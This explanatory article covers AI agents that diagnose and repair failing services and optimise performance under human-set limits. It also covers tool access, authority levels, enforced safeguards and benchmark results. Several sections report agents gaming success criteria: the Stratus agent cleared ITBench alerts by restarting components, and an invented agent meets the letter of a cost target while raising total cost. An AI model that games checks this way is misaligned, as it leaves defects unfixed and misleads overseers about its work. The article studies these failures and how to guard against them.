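# AI agents in engineering operations: diagnosis, performance work and code changes under human-set limits

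## What infrastructure agents do and how they work

An infrastructure agent is an AI system that pursues an operational goal by repeatedly observing running software, using tools and choosing its next step. The goal might be to restore a failing payment service or to cut the processor time a search service uses for each query. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, usually chooses the next step, while ordinary programs take measurements and run commands. People set the goal, decide which systems the agent may touch and review important changes.

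Companies that run online services employed operations engineers to keep them running long before AI agents existed, and still do. Many firms now call the job site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's name for it. In the *Introduction* to Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, the founder of the company's SRE group says such a team is responsible for a service's availability, latency (how long a request takes), efficiency, monitoring, emergency response and capacity planning, and for controlling changes to it.

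Engineers have handed agents two jobs from that list. One is restoring a failing service. An alert fires, someone has to find out what broke, and success is usually measured by the time to repair. A wrong action can make the outage worse for customers. The other job is making working software cheaper or faster to run, so that the same work needs fewer machines. This leaves time to measure, but the gain may be a few percent, which random variation easily hides. The faster program is also worthless if it returns wrong answers.

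These jobs overlap. Google counts a slowdown as a loss of capacity, because software gets slower as load rises and eventually stops responding. A performance regression (a change after which software uses more time, memory or power for the same work) can therefore cause an outage without any further mistake.

### What an agent can read and what it can change

Running software produces records called telemetry. Logs are messages about single events, such as a refused connection. Metrics are numbers over time, such as memory use or requests per second. A trace follows one request through several services and shows where it waited. People and agents investigating a fault also use the deployment history, configuration and code. Even together, these sources give an incomplete picture. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a research survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), points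 out that systems keep only a sample of traces, clocks are out of sync and some logs are missing. If a fact was never recorded, an investigator can't recover it by reasoning. Queues and retries can also make a component affected by a fault look worse than the one that caused it.

A team needs a target to decide whether a service is failing. A service-level objective is a stated target, such as answering 99.9% of requests within 300 milliseconds. Google's teams subtract the availability target from 100% and treat the remainder as an "error budget" that they may use for risky launches. A 99.99% target leaves 0.01%, or a little over four minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

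Performance work uses profilers and benchmark runs. A profiler measures how much processor time or memory each function in a running program uses. A benchmark run executes software repeatedly and measures its speed or resource use.

Changes normally reach users in stages. An engineer or an agent submits a pull request, a proposed code change that automatic checks and a reviewer examine before anyone merges it. A canary release then puts the new version on a small share of machines or users and stops if measurements worsen. Rollback returns the system to its previous version. These precautions exist because roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, according to Google's SRE group. The latest release is therefore a reasonable place to start any investigation. An agent's own repairs can also cause outages, since they too are changes to a live system.

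### The loop

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, another chapter of the same book, describes troubleshooting as the hypothetico-deductive method, in which engineers collect observations, propose explanations and test them. An infrastructure agent runs that method as a loop. It starts from an alert or, in performance work, from a target such as "cut memory use by a tenth without slowing responses". It queries telemetry through its tools and forms several possible explanations for the symptoms. It should then choose an observation that would help tell those explanations apart. For example, if slow responses could stem from a bad release or a surge of customers, checking the latency graph again won't show which is the cause, but comparing machines on the old and new versions might.

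Once only one explanation remains, the agent proposes or makes a change, depending on its permissions, and measures again. If the service meets its objective, the agent stops. If not, it treats the failed repair as new evidence and repeats the loop. It should also stop when it has no more useful observations to make, and hand the case to a person with its findings. Performance work follows the same order. The agent uses a profiler to find the code that uses the most time or resources, runs benchmarks before and after the change, and usually ends by opening a pull request.

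Zhao and colleagues write a single turn of this loop as

dₜ ~ π(Bₜ, O₀:ₜ, Gₜ, Kₜ, T, P)

where dₜ is the agent's decision at time t and π is the rule, possibly a random one, by which it decides. The inputs are the current candidate causes (B), everything observed so far (O), the map of which services depend on which (G), operational knowledge such as written procedures (K), the catalogue of tools (T) and the permissions (P). The decision can be a query, a test, an action, a handover or a stop. One condition goes with the formula: if the decision is an action, it must belong to the set that the agent may take without a new human decision. Evidence changes B and so can make the agent surer of its diagnosis. It does not enlarge that set, however sure the agent becomes.

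Real agents follow the outline unevenly. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 90 failures in live systems for testing agents and analyzes the commands that agents issued. The agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first attempt at repair, but they were bad at considering more than one explanation. When the researchers added harmless disturbances as distractions, every agent treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure it was looking for. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause and discarded it because it was unrelated to the distraction. Checking the result of a repair made up for some of this. Without distractions, Stratus, a research agent for operations work, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a right one, because it tried something else when the failure persisted.

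Unlike earlier operations software, agents choose the next step themselves. Teams were using machine learning for this work, under the label AIOps, well before language models. DeepLog, for example, learned the normal order of log messages and flagged departures from it, and MicroRank used traces to rank the components most likely to be at fault. Each turned prepared inputs into a score or a list, and an engineer decided where to look next. Zhao and colleagues report that, in production comparisons, much of the agents' advantage came from the extra evidence they gathered rather than from better reasoning over the same evidence. The older methods are still better suited than language models to scoring measurements constantly, and agents can use them as tools.

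### One incident, from alert to recovery

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their terms with a payment service. A new release keeps objects in a cache, which holds data in memory in case the program needs it again, but the cache has no size limit. As memory use grows, the program stalls for garbage collection, which automatically frees memory the program no longer needs. Payment calls slow down, and the checkout service resends calls that aren't answered in time. The extra traffic slows payments further until the service misses its objective and an alert fires.

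The alert shows only the end of this chain, which is that payments are slow. Suppose the agent starts with three possible explanations: a rush of customers, a slow database and a fault in the release. The payment service is receiving more requests than usual, which fits a rush. But traces show a normal number of checkouts, each calling the payment service several times, and a database responding as quickly as before. The agent then compares memory use across machines and finds that it began climbing steadily on each one when the new release was installed, so a fault in the release is the explanation that remains.

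The quickest repair is a restart, which empties the cache, ends the stalls and lowers latency. But the faulty release is still running, and memory starts to climb again. The restart is a mitigation, an action that restores service whether or not it removes the root cause. Rolling back the release does remove the root cause, which Zhao and colleagues define as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on. The root cause need not be the first event in time or the component with the most alarming graphs, and an incident can have more than one.

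Mitigation is still useful. In Google's *Practices*, the part of the book on day-to-day work, engineers advise that a team can make a problem go away without fixing it permanently, by switching off some features for a while or directing traffic to a healthy copy of the service. While customers are abandoning orders, a restart that keeps the service working for half an hour may be the right first step. The danger is that the agent stops there. Clark and colleagues note that a generic loop of restarts could "solve" 8 of the 18 repair tasks in an earlier test suite, ITBench, by clearing the alert without fixing the defect. In their own suite, the type of command that restarts a deployment made up 29 to 40% of the state-changing commands from Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI.

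An agent can repair a fault without diagnosing it correctly. Clark and colleagues saw successful repairs in 22 to 62% of the runs in which the diagnosis was wrong, depending on the agent and whether distractions were present. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy and never learned why it helped.

After the rollback, the agent still has to measure whether customers can pay, because the deployment system's success message only confirms that the command went through. Payments can stay slow after the original cause is gone because retries keep the service overloaded. Clark and colleagues deliberately caused this kind of failure, known as a metastable failure, in a hotel booking application. They gave the application a 50-millisecond timeout and 30 retries, sent it 3,000 requests a second and then briefly starved it of processor time. The requests timed out and retried together,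 and the overload continued after the processor shortage ended.

Zhao and colleagues consider the payment service recovered only when it meets its objective again and the queues downstream have returned to an acceptable level. Checking memory too would be sensible, because the latency graphs could look the same five minutes after a restart as they do five minutes after a rollback, while memory would be climbing again only after the restart. The permanent repair, a size limit on the cache, can go through an ordinary pull request once customers can pay again.

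### How a model reaches its tools

A language model produces text, so it needs other software to read a trace or roll back a release. That software turns the model's output into a command and returns the result. Developers used to write a new connection for each data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* proposed a single open standard to replace these separate connections.

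The protocol, MCP for short, has three participants. The host is the application that runs the model. A server is a program that offers tools, for example one that searches logs. For each server, the host creates a client, which maintains the connection. The architecture overview from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes the exchange. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description of what it does and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The host passes this list to the model. On each turn of the loop, when the model picks a tool, the host intercepts the choice, sends the appropriate server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, and gives the result to the model, which can then choose again.

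Clark and colleagues gave their test suite separate MCP servers for metrics, logs, traces and control of the cluster (the group of machines that runs the software). An agent on the payment incident would need about the same set. Their control server accepts commands to read the cluster's state and to change it, which is convenient in a laboratory. For production, Zhao and colleagues recommend separate, narrowly defined operations for reading, testing and writing.

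The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits when they announced its July 2026 version. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated build systems can fetch the same package repeatedly. In the same announcement, Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a telemetry company, says agents now make nearly 20% of the monthly interactive queries on its service. This figure comes from a partner's testimonial, but it counts queries and is more relevant to operations work than the download total.

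The draft Model Context Protocol specification lets the model choose and call tools by itself. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. A server can also interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation, which Supabase, a database company, wants for queries that would delete data. The confirmation request protects the data only if the host shows it to a person. A server sets an enforced limit, one that holds whatever the agent decides, if it offers only the tools that the caller's credentials permit and checks those credentials on every call.

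### Four levels of authority

Two agents can run the same loop with very different permissions. Zhao and colleagues sort systems by the strongest thing each one did in its evaluation without a new human decision. The ranking reflects authority and is a poor measure of skill, so a simple controller with one pre-approved recovery action can rank above a system that is excellent at diagnosis.

At the lowest level, the agent advises by retrieving, summarising and recommending, while a person selects the evidence and carries out every action. For example, Xpert, which its developers say they have deployed, suggests the next diagnostic query to an engineer, who decides whether to run it.

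An agent with read-only tools chooses its own queries. RCAgent, which works inside an Alibaba Cloud workflow, calls one tool after another to find the cause of a fault, the evidence for it and the team responsible. In the payment incident, such an agent would report the release as the cause, and an engineer would roll it back.

An agent that acts under supervision needs write access, which is permission to change a system and not just read from it. The agent, typically a program that works through a runbook (a written procedure for a known problem), prepares a specific change, shows a preview and makes the change only after a person approves it. Zhao and colleagues found no evaluations of systems at this level. The closest was a project in which a language model wrote repair scripts for Ansible, an automation tool. The project's developers tested whether the scripts worked, but not whether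 they were safe to run in production.

At the highest level, people define in advance which reversible actions the agent may take on its own, and review the exceptions afterwards. Stratus, which works at this level, separates the agents that only read from the one that makes repairs, and it can undo its own changes. Its developers have evaluated it only in test environments.

Of the 22 language-model systems in the audit, 14 advised, six investigated and two acted alone. None asked for approval before acting, which is odd because that seems like the natural step between investigating and acting alone. The gap may reflect what researchers publish more than what companies run. Zhao and colleagues excluded claims that rested only on marketing, and a commercial product that asks before each rollback may never have been described in a paper.

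## Goals and limits that people set for an agent

An authority level determines which actions an agent may take without asking, but not what it should achieve or what would count as damage. A manager who asks an engineer to make the search service cheaper to run doesn't need to add that the answers must stay correct and that customers shouldn't notice, because the engineer already knows. A capable model may well guess the same conditions, but nobody can hold an agent to a condition that they never wrote down. People therefore have to write out the goal and its conditions, as far as possible in terms that software can check.

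### From an intention to a task

A written task centers on a target metric, the number the agent tries to improve. It also includes guard metrics, which must not get worse as a result. The task specifies which files and actions the agent may use, its budget, when it should stop and when it must ask a person. The specification below is a fictional example for an online shop's search service.

| Part of the task | Wording |
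|---|---|
| Target metric | Cut the search service's processor time per search by 10%, with the old and new versions running on the same recorded traffic |
| Guard metric | Keep 99th-percentile latency (the time within which 99% of searches get an answer) under 250 ms |
| Permitted files | Edit two directories only, `ranking/` and `cache/` |
| Forbidden action | Leave the database schema, the definition of its tables and columns, alone |
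| Budget | At most 40 benchmark runs and eight hours |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the target is met and latency is within its limit, when the budget runs out, or after five changes in a row without a measurable gain |
| Ask a person | If the task seems to need a file outside the two directories, or if the two versions return different results for the same search |
| Release | Install on 1% of machines first |

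The exact wording of the target and the limit matters. The target is processor time per search because total processor use falls every night, when there are fewer customers, even if the agent changes nothing. The latency limit is looser than it looks, because if 99% of searches currently finish within 180 ms, the agent may slow them down by almost 70 ms and still comply. That slowdown may be acceptable in exchange for using fewer machines, but someone should make that choice deliberately.

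Zhao and colleagues think even agents that can only read need a budget and a stopping rule. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) warn in *STRATUS*, their paper on the Stratus agent, that an agent that never stops can waste computing resources or destabilize the system it is supposed to repair.

Conditions for when an agent should ask a person work best when they don't depend on the agent's confidence. "Ask if you are unsure" helps only if that confidence tracks how often the agent is right, but a short script can check whether a file is outside two directories. Nissist, one of the two systems in the audit by Zhao and colleagues that act alone, uses this kind of condition. It carries out the actions its software supports and passes everything else to the engineer on call.

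### Meeting the letter of the specification

Suppose each search uses 40 ms of processor time in the search service and 10 ms in the database. The agent rewrites the ranking code so that the database sorts the results. The search service now uses 35 ms, a cut of 12.5%, but the database uses 17 ms, so total processor time per search has risen from 50 to 52 ms. Yet latency is 230 ms, the results are identical, and the agent edited only permitted files and did not change the schema.

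The first stage of the release wouldn't reveal the problem either. With the new version on 1% of machines, the database's average search time would rise from 10 to 10.07 ms, which nobody would notice amid normal variation.

The fix is to measure processor time across every service that a search passes through, or to make database time a guard metric. But the agent could then store search results for an hour and show customers outdated prices, unless another guard metric limits the age of the results. Guard metrics only prevent the shortcuts that somebody anticipated. To catch others, a reviewer has to check how the agent achieved the saving as well as how large it was.

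This also happens outside invented shops. ITBench, the test suite that a generic loop of restarts could partly solve, scores a repair mainly on whether the alerts have cleared. Chen and colleagues found that Stratus had learned to meet this criterion. In eight problems it restarted the failing parts one by one, which worked because the artificial fault didn't survive a restart.

### Why a prompt is not enough

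If an operator put the whole specification into the agent's prompt, the model would probably follow most of it most of the time. But the model also bases its next step on pages of telemetry and its own earlier mistakes. Logs can contain misleading text, so operators must treat them as untrusted input.

An enforced limit blocks a forbidden action even if the model attempts it. For example, if the agent's database account has no permission to alter tables, the database will reject any attempt to do so. A prompt that forbids schema changes protects the schema only as long as the model complies.

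Chen and colleagues give an idea of how often such refusals are needed. Without Stratus's command filter, 10.5% of the commands it issued with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would have left the agent hanging. These commands mainly threatened the agent's own progress, since a typical one opened an interactive terminal and waited for someone to type.

People still need prompts to ask an agent to keep the code readable or to explain why the company wants to save processor time, because they can't do either through a permission system. But a prompt is a poor place for a rule if breaking it would cause serious damage.

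### The enforced limits, in order of action

The first limit, set before the agent starts work, is on its credentials. These should give access only to the systems that the task needs and should expire soon afterwards. For the search task, the agent should be able to read telemetry and submit pull requests to one code repository for eight hours. It then cannot access the payment system, and a credential leaked from an old log will no longer work. Narrow credentials don't prevent bad work within the permitted systems, such as a bad change to the ranking code.

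Within those credentials, the agent should start with read-only tools and receive write access through a separate tool when it has a specific change to make. This prevents hasty repairs in the middle of an investigation and accidental changes from commands meant only to read. Even read-only tools can slow an already struggling database with a heavy query or expose passwords and customer data in logs. Zhao and colleagues want the software between the agent and the platform to remove secrets before the agent sees a result.

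The policy layer is software that checks each command against written rules before running it. In the design by Zhao and colleagues, it also checks the command's parameters, tracks the budget and records where each piece of information came from. Each tool's definition includes the identity it runs under, its time limit and the kind of side effects it has.

Stratus, for example, applies such rules to Kubernetes, a widely used platform for running software on many machines. Its filter rejects any command that deletes a namespace, the compartment that holds an application's components. It also rejects commands that contain other commands. One forbidden example fetches the names of all running components and deletes whatever is returned, so the filter can't determine in advance what would be deleted. Chen and colleagues explain that single commands are easy to check, but nobody can verify every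 expression a model might write in a command shell.

A policy layer detects forbidden kinds of action but is much worse at detecting a permitted action with the wrong content, because setting a timeout to 50 milliseconds looks just like setting it to 500. In the invented shop, it would block an edit to the payment code but allow the database-sorting trick. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not capture every destructive command.

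The next step is a dry run, in which the platform processes the command and reports what would happen, without saving anything. This catches misspelled names, invalid settings and changes that would touch more components than the agent intended. It can't show how software behaves under load. The release with the unlimited cache from the payment incident would have passed, because nothing was wrong with it until memory filled up. In Stratus, this step also depends partly on the agent following instructions. The designers tell it to use dry runs where it can, and the agent decides how to interpret the output.

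Once a change goes live, a canary release limits how many customers it reaches. If the shop has 1,000 search machines and the canary runs on ten, a version that crashes on startup takes down only those ten. A canary protects less against slow faults. For example, a one-hour canary can miss a memory leak that takes a day to do harm. It protects least against damage to anything the machines share, because ten machines writing corrupt records to a common database can damage data for all customers.

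After a change, a person or program has to decide whether it worked by checking measured postconditions, which are statements that must now be true, such as "latency is under 250 ms". Stratus checks whether the alert has cleared, whether users' requests succeed, and whether the components have a healthy status. One of its test runs shows why a single check isn't enough. A service had started with the wrong program file, and every component had a healthy status, but 115 of 117 simulated requests failed. The agent kept investigating, found the wrong file and replaced it, and the requests stopped failing. Postconditions can't catch problems in quantities that nobody measures, or problems that appear after measurement stops.

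If a postcondition fails, automatic rollback restores the system's previous version without needing the agent's agreement. This limits how long a bad change stays live, even if the agent doesn't recognize its mistake. But rollback doesn't undo everything the change did. Records that the new code altered stay altered, and an overload sustained by retries can continue after the code that started it is removed.

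Backups let a team recover data if the other safeguards fail. They need to be isolated from the agent's credentials, because one wrong command can destroy both the data and the backups if the same account can delete both. Even a good backup lacks any changes customers made after it was created, and restoring it may take hours. A team that has never practiced a restore can't be sure that its backups work.

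Most of these precautions are older than AI agents, and there is little direct evidence of how well they work with agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, finds that support for practices such as checking agents' actions against the live system and rolling them back comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. The designers of Stratus at least state clearly what its rollback is supposed to guarantee.

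### Stratus and Transactional Non-Regression

Stratus divides its work among four agents. A detection agent notices the failure and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, and both have read-only access. A mitigation agent plans and carries out repairs, and an undo agent reverses them when they don't help. A program with fixed rules, rather than a language model, decides which agent runs next.

To know whether a repair helped, Stratus needs a number for how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a system state *s* as

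μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service agreements and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that express how much each kind of trouble matters. A system that is completely down has infinite severity.

The mitigation agent runs commands in batches called transactions, whose changes are either all kept or all undone. It records the system's state, runs the batch and measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before and the system hasn't crashed, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

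Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a repair that shuts down all copies of a service, patches it with a faulty version and restarts three copies. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so Stratus undoes the batch, which returns severity to 15. When the patch is sound, the same procedure raises severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, and Stratus keeps the patch.

The resulting property, called Transactional Non-Regression, has two parts. Stratus can always undo an unsuccessful repair, and between transactions severity never exceeds *b*, its value when the agent found the failure. The second part holds because severity starts at *b* and reading doesn't change it. After a transaction, severity is no higher than before if Stratus keeps the transaction, and the same as before if Stratus undoes it. So no sequence of these steps can end with severity above *b*.

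All of this depends on three assumptions.

1. Only one agent writes at a time. The fixed program gives the mitigation agent or the undo agent a lock, and the other has to wait.
2. Undo is faithful, so it restores the recorded state exactly. Stratus keeps a stack of its changes together with the earlier state of each component, and works backwards through it. This suits Kubernetes, where operators declare the state they want and the platform keeps adjusting the system to match. Handing it the old declaration usually brings the old state back.
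3. The risk is bounded, because a transaction may contain at most *K* commands. Chen and colleagues set *K* to 20 after finding that agents gained little from more than about 15 steps.

The guarantee covers only the states that other agents see between transactions, so the agent can still make things worse for customers during a transaction. In the successful patch above, severity rose to 22 while the service had no running copies. A limit of 20 commands also doesn't restrict how long they take or how much harm each can do.

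The proof has another weakness in the step that treats reading as changing nothing. The agent's reading doesn't change the system, but failing systems often get worse by themselves. In the payment incident, memory keeps climbing while the agent reads logs. The lock also covers only Stratus's own agents, so an engineer working on the same outage could change a component in the middle of a transaction, and undo might then erase the engineer's fix.

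Stratus measures severity by alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. If a repair deletes old customer records and no alert fires, severity stays the same and Stratus keeps the change. To prevent this, Stratus refuses commands it cannot undo or replaces them with reversible ones, so that "delete this file" becomes "move this file to a backup volume". Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo cannot be achieved for data inside applications or for interactions with outside systems, so Zhao and colleagues classify the guarantee as conditional.

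### What undo added in tests

Chen and colleagues ran Stratus on two suites, ITBench and AIOpsLab, where agents also have to repair deliberately broken applications. They then removed the undo agent but allowed repeated attempts, and finally allowed only one attempt. All results in the table are for GPT-4o.

| Version of Stratus | Repaired in AIOpsLab (of 13) | Repaired in ITBench (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
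| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |
| Repeated attempts, no undo | 3 | 9 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 9 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying barely helped unless Stratus first undid its failed changes. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs make the system less healthy, so each new attempt starts from a worse state. Undo also made Stratus faster, at about 812 seconds per problem compared with 1,222 without it. A single attempt took 73 seconds but usually failed.

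Undo made no difference to the score on ITBench. Restarts solved eight of the problems and rarely left anything to clean up. The agent could also easily spot many mistakes, such as asking for a software version that doesn't exist, and correct them on its next try. Undo seems to help when a failed attempt leaves damage that blocks the next one, and AIOpsLab has more problems where this happens.

Six additional repairs out of 13 is encouraging but limited evidence, especially since it comes from one model that is now two years old. The scores also count only successful repairs, which is different from measuring the safety property. A version without undo could have scored as well on ITBench while leaving misconfigured components that raised no alert, a risk that Chen and colleagues mention.

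### AOI and the separation of reading from repair

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system with an Observer that plans but can't run commands. To get information, the Observer sends a Probe, which has read-only access. To make a change, it sends an Executor, which may use only commands that match one of 47 approved patterns. A Compressor condenses the output, and the Observer receives only the condensed version.

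Stratus's filter works largely from a list of forbidden forms, so it can let through a dangerous command that its designers forgot to list. An approved list would block that command, but it would also block a good repair if the designers forgot to include a command the repair needs. For an agent working unattended on a live system, blocking a good repair is usually the better mistake, provided that someone is available to take over.

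Yang and colleagues write that AOI can trigger changes only after it has gathered and verified enough evidence. Only the list of patterns is enforced. The Observer, a language model, judges when the evidence is sufficient, and the Executor can choose to ask for one more check before it acts. When a command fails, the Executor analyzes the error and writes a corrected command, whereas Stratus would return to the earlier state.

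With the small model GPT-4o-mini, AOI repaired 7 of the 13 AIOpsLab failures and Stratus repaired 3. Yang and colleagues credit AOI's separation of reading and writing, and argue that restricting an agent can make it more capable because it has to collect evidence first. They may be right, but the comparison can't establish this because Stratus also separates reading from writing. AOI also has a different memory and condenses its inputs, and the comparison doesn't test these differences separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, repaired 10 of the 13 in AIOpsLab's plain reference agent, which has neither system's structure. A better model apparently increased the number of repairs more than either design did.

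Yang and colleagues also report that premature repairs by Stratus corrupted the state of the system, a finding that deserves more attention than the scores. If undo is faithful, such corruption shouldn't last beyond the end of a transaction. Either undo was not fully faithful in those runs, or the severity measure missed the corruption. Chen and colleagues had allowed for both weaknesses.

### Actions that can't be undone

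*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. An agent can reverse a changed setting by restoring the old value. It can compensate for a charge to a customer's card with a refund, though both entries stay on the statement. Sending a message to ten thousand customers is irreversible, and so is deleting data that exists nowhere else.

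Even a reversible action is difficult to handle if the agent doesn't know whether it happened. Sah and colleagues tested this by letting an operation succeed on a remote server and then dropping the confirmation, so that the agent saw an error. An agent that tries again in this situation may, for example, charge a customer twice. Across 12 tasks, agents that retried without checking whether the operation had succeeded caused duplicate effects in 53.33% of trials.

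The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognize a repeated request and ignore it. For the three services in the study that supported such keys, including wire transfers, agents recovered every time without a duplicate. But most of the services ignored the keys, so duplicates across all tasks fell only to 45.42%. The agents ran on small open models, and stronger ones might check before trying again, but the keys would still work only on servers that read them.

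Undoing an agent's changes can itself cause harm. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected public reports of people using recovery features in real work with agents, most of them coding agents. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes. In another product, Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. Only one of 15 reports about rollback or undo describes a full recovery.

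This is not a failure rate, because most of the reports are complaints on GitHub, and few people file a complaint when undo works. In the same search, Hapuarachchi looked at 38 agent products and platforms and found none that can compensate for effects an agent has already had on outside systems, a finding that depends less on who complains. Researchers have evaluated such compensation in three systems, but nobody has publicly reported operating any of them.

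*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a policy layer in which a small trusted program checks, before running a repair, whether each action can be repeated, reversed or compensated. Irreversible actions need emergency permission. The program also limits how quickly repairs may follow each other and which services they may touch. It relies on traces to work out which services belong together, so if the traces are incomplete, it will apply its limits to the wrong group. The proposed system therefore caps the size of these groups and passes doubtful ones to a person.

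People can do some of this sorting in advance when they write the specification. In the invented shop, the rule about the database schema seems to be about ownership, but it also prevents a change that only looks reversible. If the agent deletes a column, it can add the column back, but that won't restore the data.

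## Experiments on finding and repairing faults

Restricting an agent's actions limits the harm from a wrong repair but doesn't make the repair correct. To measure how often agents find the cause of a fault and fix it, researchers mostly break software on purpose. Because they already know the cause, they can check the agent's answer, which is harder after a real outage.

Some of these experiments resemble an engineer's job more than others. In the simplest, the agent receives recorded telemetry from a failure and has to name the cause. In others, it works on a running application with a single fault and can attempt a repair. In the most realistic, new faults keep arriving while the agent works. Agents do worst in this last group, but realism isn't the only reason, because the models, time limits and scoring rules differ too.

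### Recorded telemetry

A recording of a fault gives every agent the same evidence and is easy to reuse. But an agent can't repair a recorded fault, so researchers can use recordings only to test diagnosis.

In *OpenRCA* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues collected 335 failures from three enterprise systems, with more than 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces. That is far too much for a model to read at once, so they built an agent that writes Python programs to search the data. Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, solved 11.34% of the cases with this agent. The score is now only of historical interest, but researchers still use the cases.

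*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) points out that the question in each of the 335 cases states how many root causes to find. This makes the task easier in one respect than the work of an on-call engineer, who has to work out whether two alerts mean one fault or two.

The early scores also did not show why agents failed. Kim, Park, Yun and Lee (2026) ran all 335 cases with each of five models, for a total of 1,675 runs, and sorted the failures into 12 types. Some failures arose in a single agent's reasoning and others in the messages between agents.

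An agent can also reach a correct answer through a poor investigation. OpenRCA 2.0, a set of 500 cases from June 2026, therefore records the path by which each fault spread from service to service. Eleven recent models found the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases on average. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenRCA 2.0's much higher result by a looser standard, in which agents named a correct root-cause service 76.0% of the time, but followed a verified path only 61.5% of the time. Reports of success rates for diagnosis need to state what counted as success.

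Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, object that an agent searching a set of files doesn't have to know where in a system to look. In their example, an agent given a report of failed payments has to look up the payment service's dependencies, pick the order service and read its logs, which show that the database is refusing all writes. ORCA-bench, from July 2026, partly meets this objection by letting agents query six days of recorded telemetry.

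Wang and colleagues went further and recorded the system's responses. They broke two demonstration applications in 754 ways that they had confirmed on a live system, ran every supported diagnostic command against each broken application, and saved the output. An agent then investigates as if the system were running and receives the saved response to each command. Each case in the larger application has an average of 1,708 saved responses. If the agent runs a command that has no saved response, it gets an error or nothing, which it could mistake for information about the fault.

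Across eleven models, agents named both the right component and the right fault type in 59% of cases in the smaller application and 49% in the larger one. The best scores were 78% and 68%. The agents chose from a list of possible components and fault types, an aid that on-call engineers don't get.

OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the right diagnosis without collecting all the evidence for it in 33.1% of cases in one application and 29.4% in the other. Some of these answers may have been lucky picks from the list. In other cases, the people who labelled them may have required more evidence than an experienced engineer would collect, although they allowed for other routes to the same conclusion. An engineer who has to approve a rollback can't tell a lucky pick from a sound conclusion unless the agent shows its evidence.

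### How log inspection goes wrong

In August 2026, Lu and colleagues published the most detailed account of agents' investigation steps. They had nine agents investigate each of 500 recorded faults in Train Ticket, an open-source ticket-booking application, using Qwen 3.5 Plus, an inexpensive model from February 2026. They also ran one agent, ThinkDepth.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 5,000 investigations.

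The better agents usually named the right service. ThinkDepth.ai, a general research agent, named it in 79.2% of cases with Qwen and 90.0% with Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Code reached 79.6% with Qwen. The five agents designed for root cause analysis scored between 42.6% and 53.4%. Lu and colleagues attribute these lower scores to restrictions in the agents' designs. One of the five commits to an answer as soon as it can produce one, and another works from a prepared summary without querying the telemetry.

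Each agent also had to report how the fault had spread, as a set of links *E* from one service to the next. Lu and colleagues compared this with the true set *E\**:

F1 = 2·|E ∩ E\*| / (|E| + |E\*|)

If the true path has four links and the agent reports four, two of them correct, the F1 score is 2·2 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. Even in runs where the agent named the right service, no agent averaged more than 0.67. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet 4.6 in ThinkDepth.ai led the agent to name the right service more often, but raised its average F1 in those runs only from 0.66 to 0.67, so it was hardly any better at explaining how the fault had spread.

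Two of the researchers then reviewed all 154 of ThinkDepth.ai's wrong diagnoses by hand, comparing the evidence that would have settled each case with what the agent had looked at and concluded. The table shows the most informative errors. The columns add up to more than 100% because many runs contained more than one.

| Error in the investigation | Sonnet 4.6 (50 failed runs) | Qwen 3.5 Plus (104 failed runs) |
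|---|---|---|
| Never compared the telemetry with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Claimed that one service had harmed another without checking the calls between them | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Never checked the resources or restarts of a named component | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Took silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Trusted the loudest anomaly without asking whether it was cause or symptom | 42.0% | 32.7% |
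| Misread what the telemetry meant, for example by confusing the caller with the service it called | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Kept an early explanation despite later evidence against it | 28.0% | 34.6% |

In the payment incident described earlier, a single set of logs could lead an agent to make several of these errors. The checkout service writes a timeout message for every slow payment, while the stalled payment service may write very little. An agent that searches the logs for errors would find hundreds from checkout and almost none from payments, and could easily blame checkout and rule out the payment service. To avoid this, the agent has to understand that a timeout in the caller's log is evidence about the service that failed to answer.

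Sonnet misread telemetry in 43 failed runs and Qwen in 64. These runs made up a larger share of Sonnet's failures (86%, against 61.5% for Qwen) because Sonnet failed less than half as often.

Qwen more typically erred by not looking for evidence. It checked the resources of a named component in 16.6% of its runs, compared with 82.8% for Sonnet. It scored 75% on faults involving a resource shortage, against Sonnet's 94%. The two were level on faults in web requests, which show up in ordinary traces and logs. Qwen also tended to repeat itself. It made five trace queries in a row about once per investigation, and it acted on the result of its previous query in only a quarter of its steps, while Sonnet did so in just over half.

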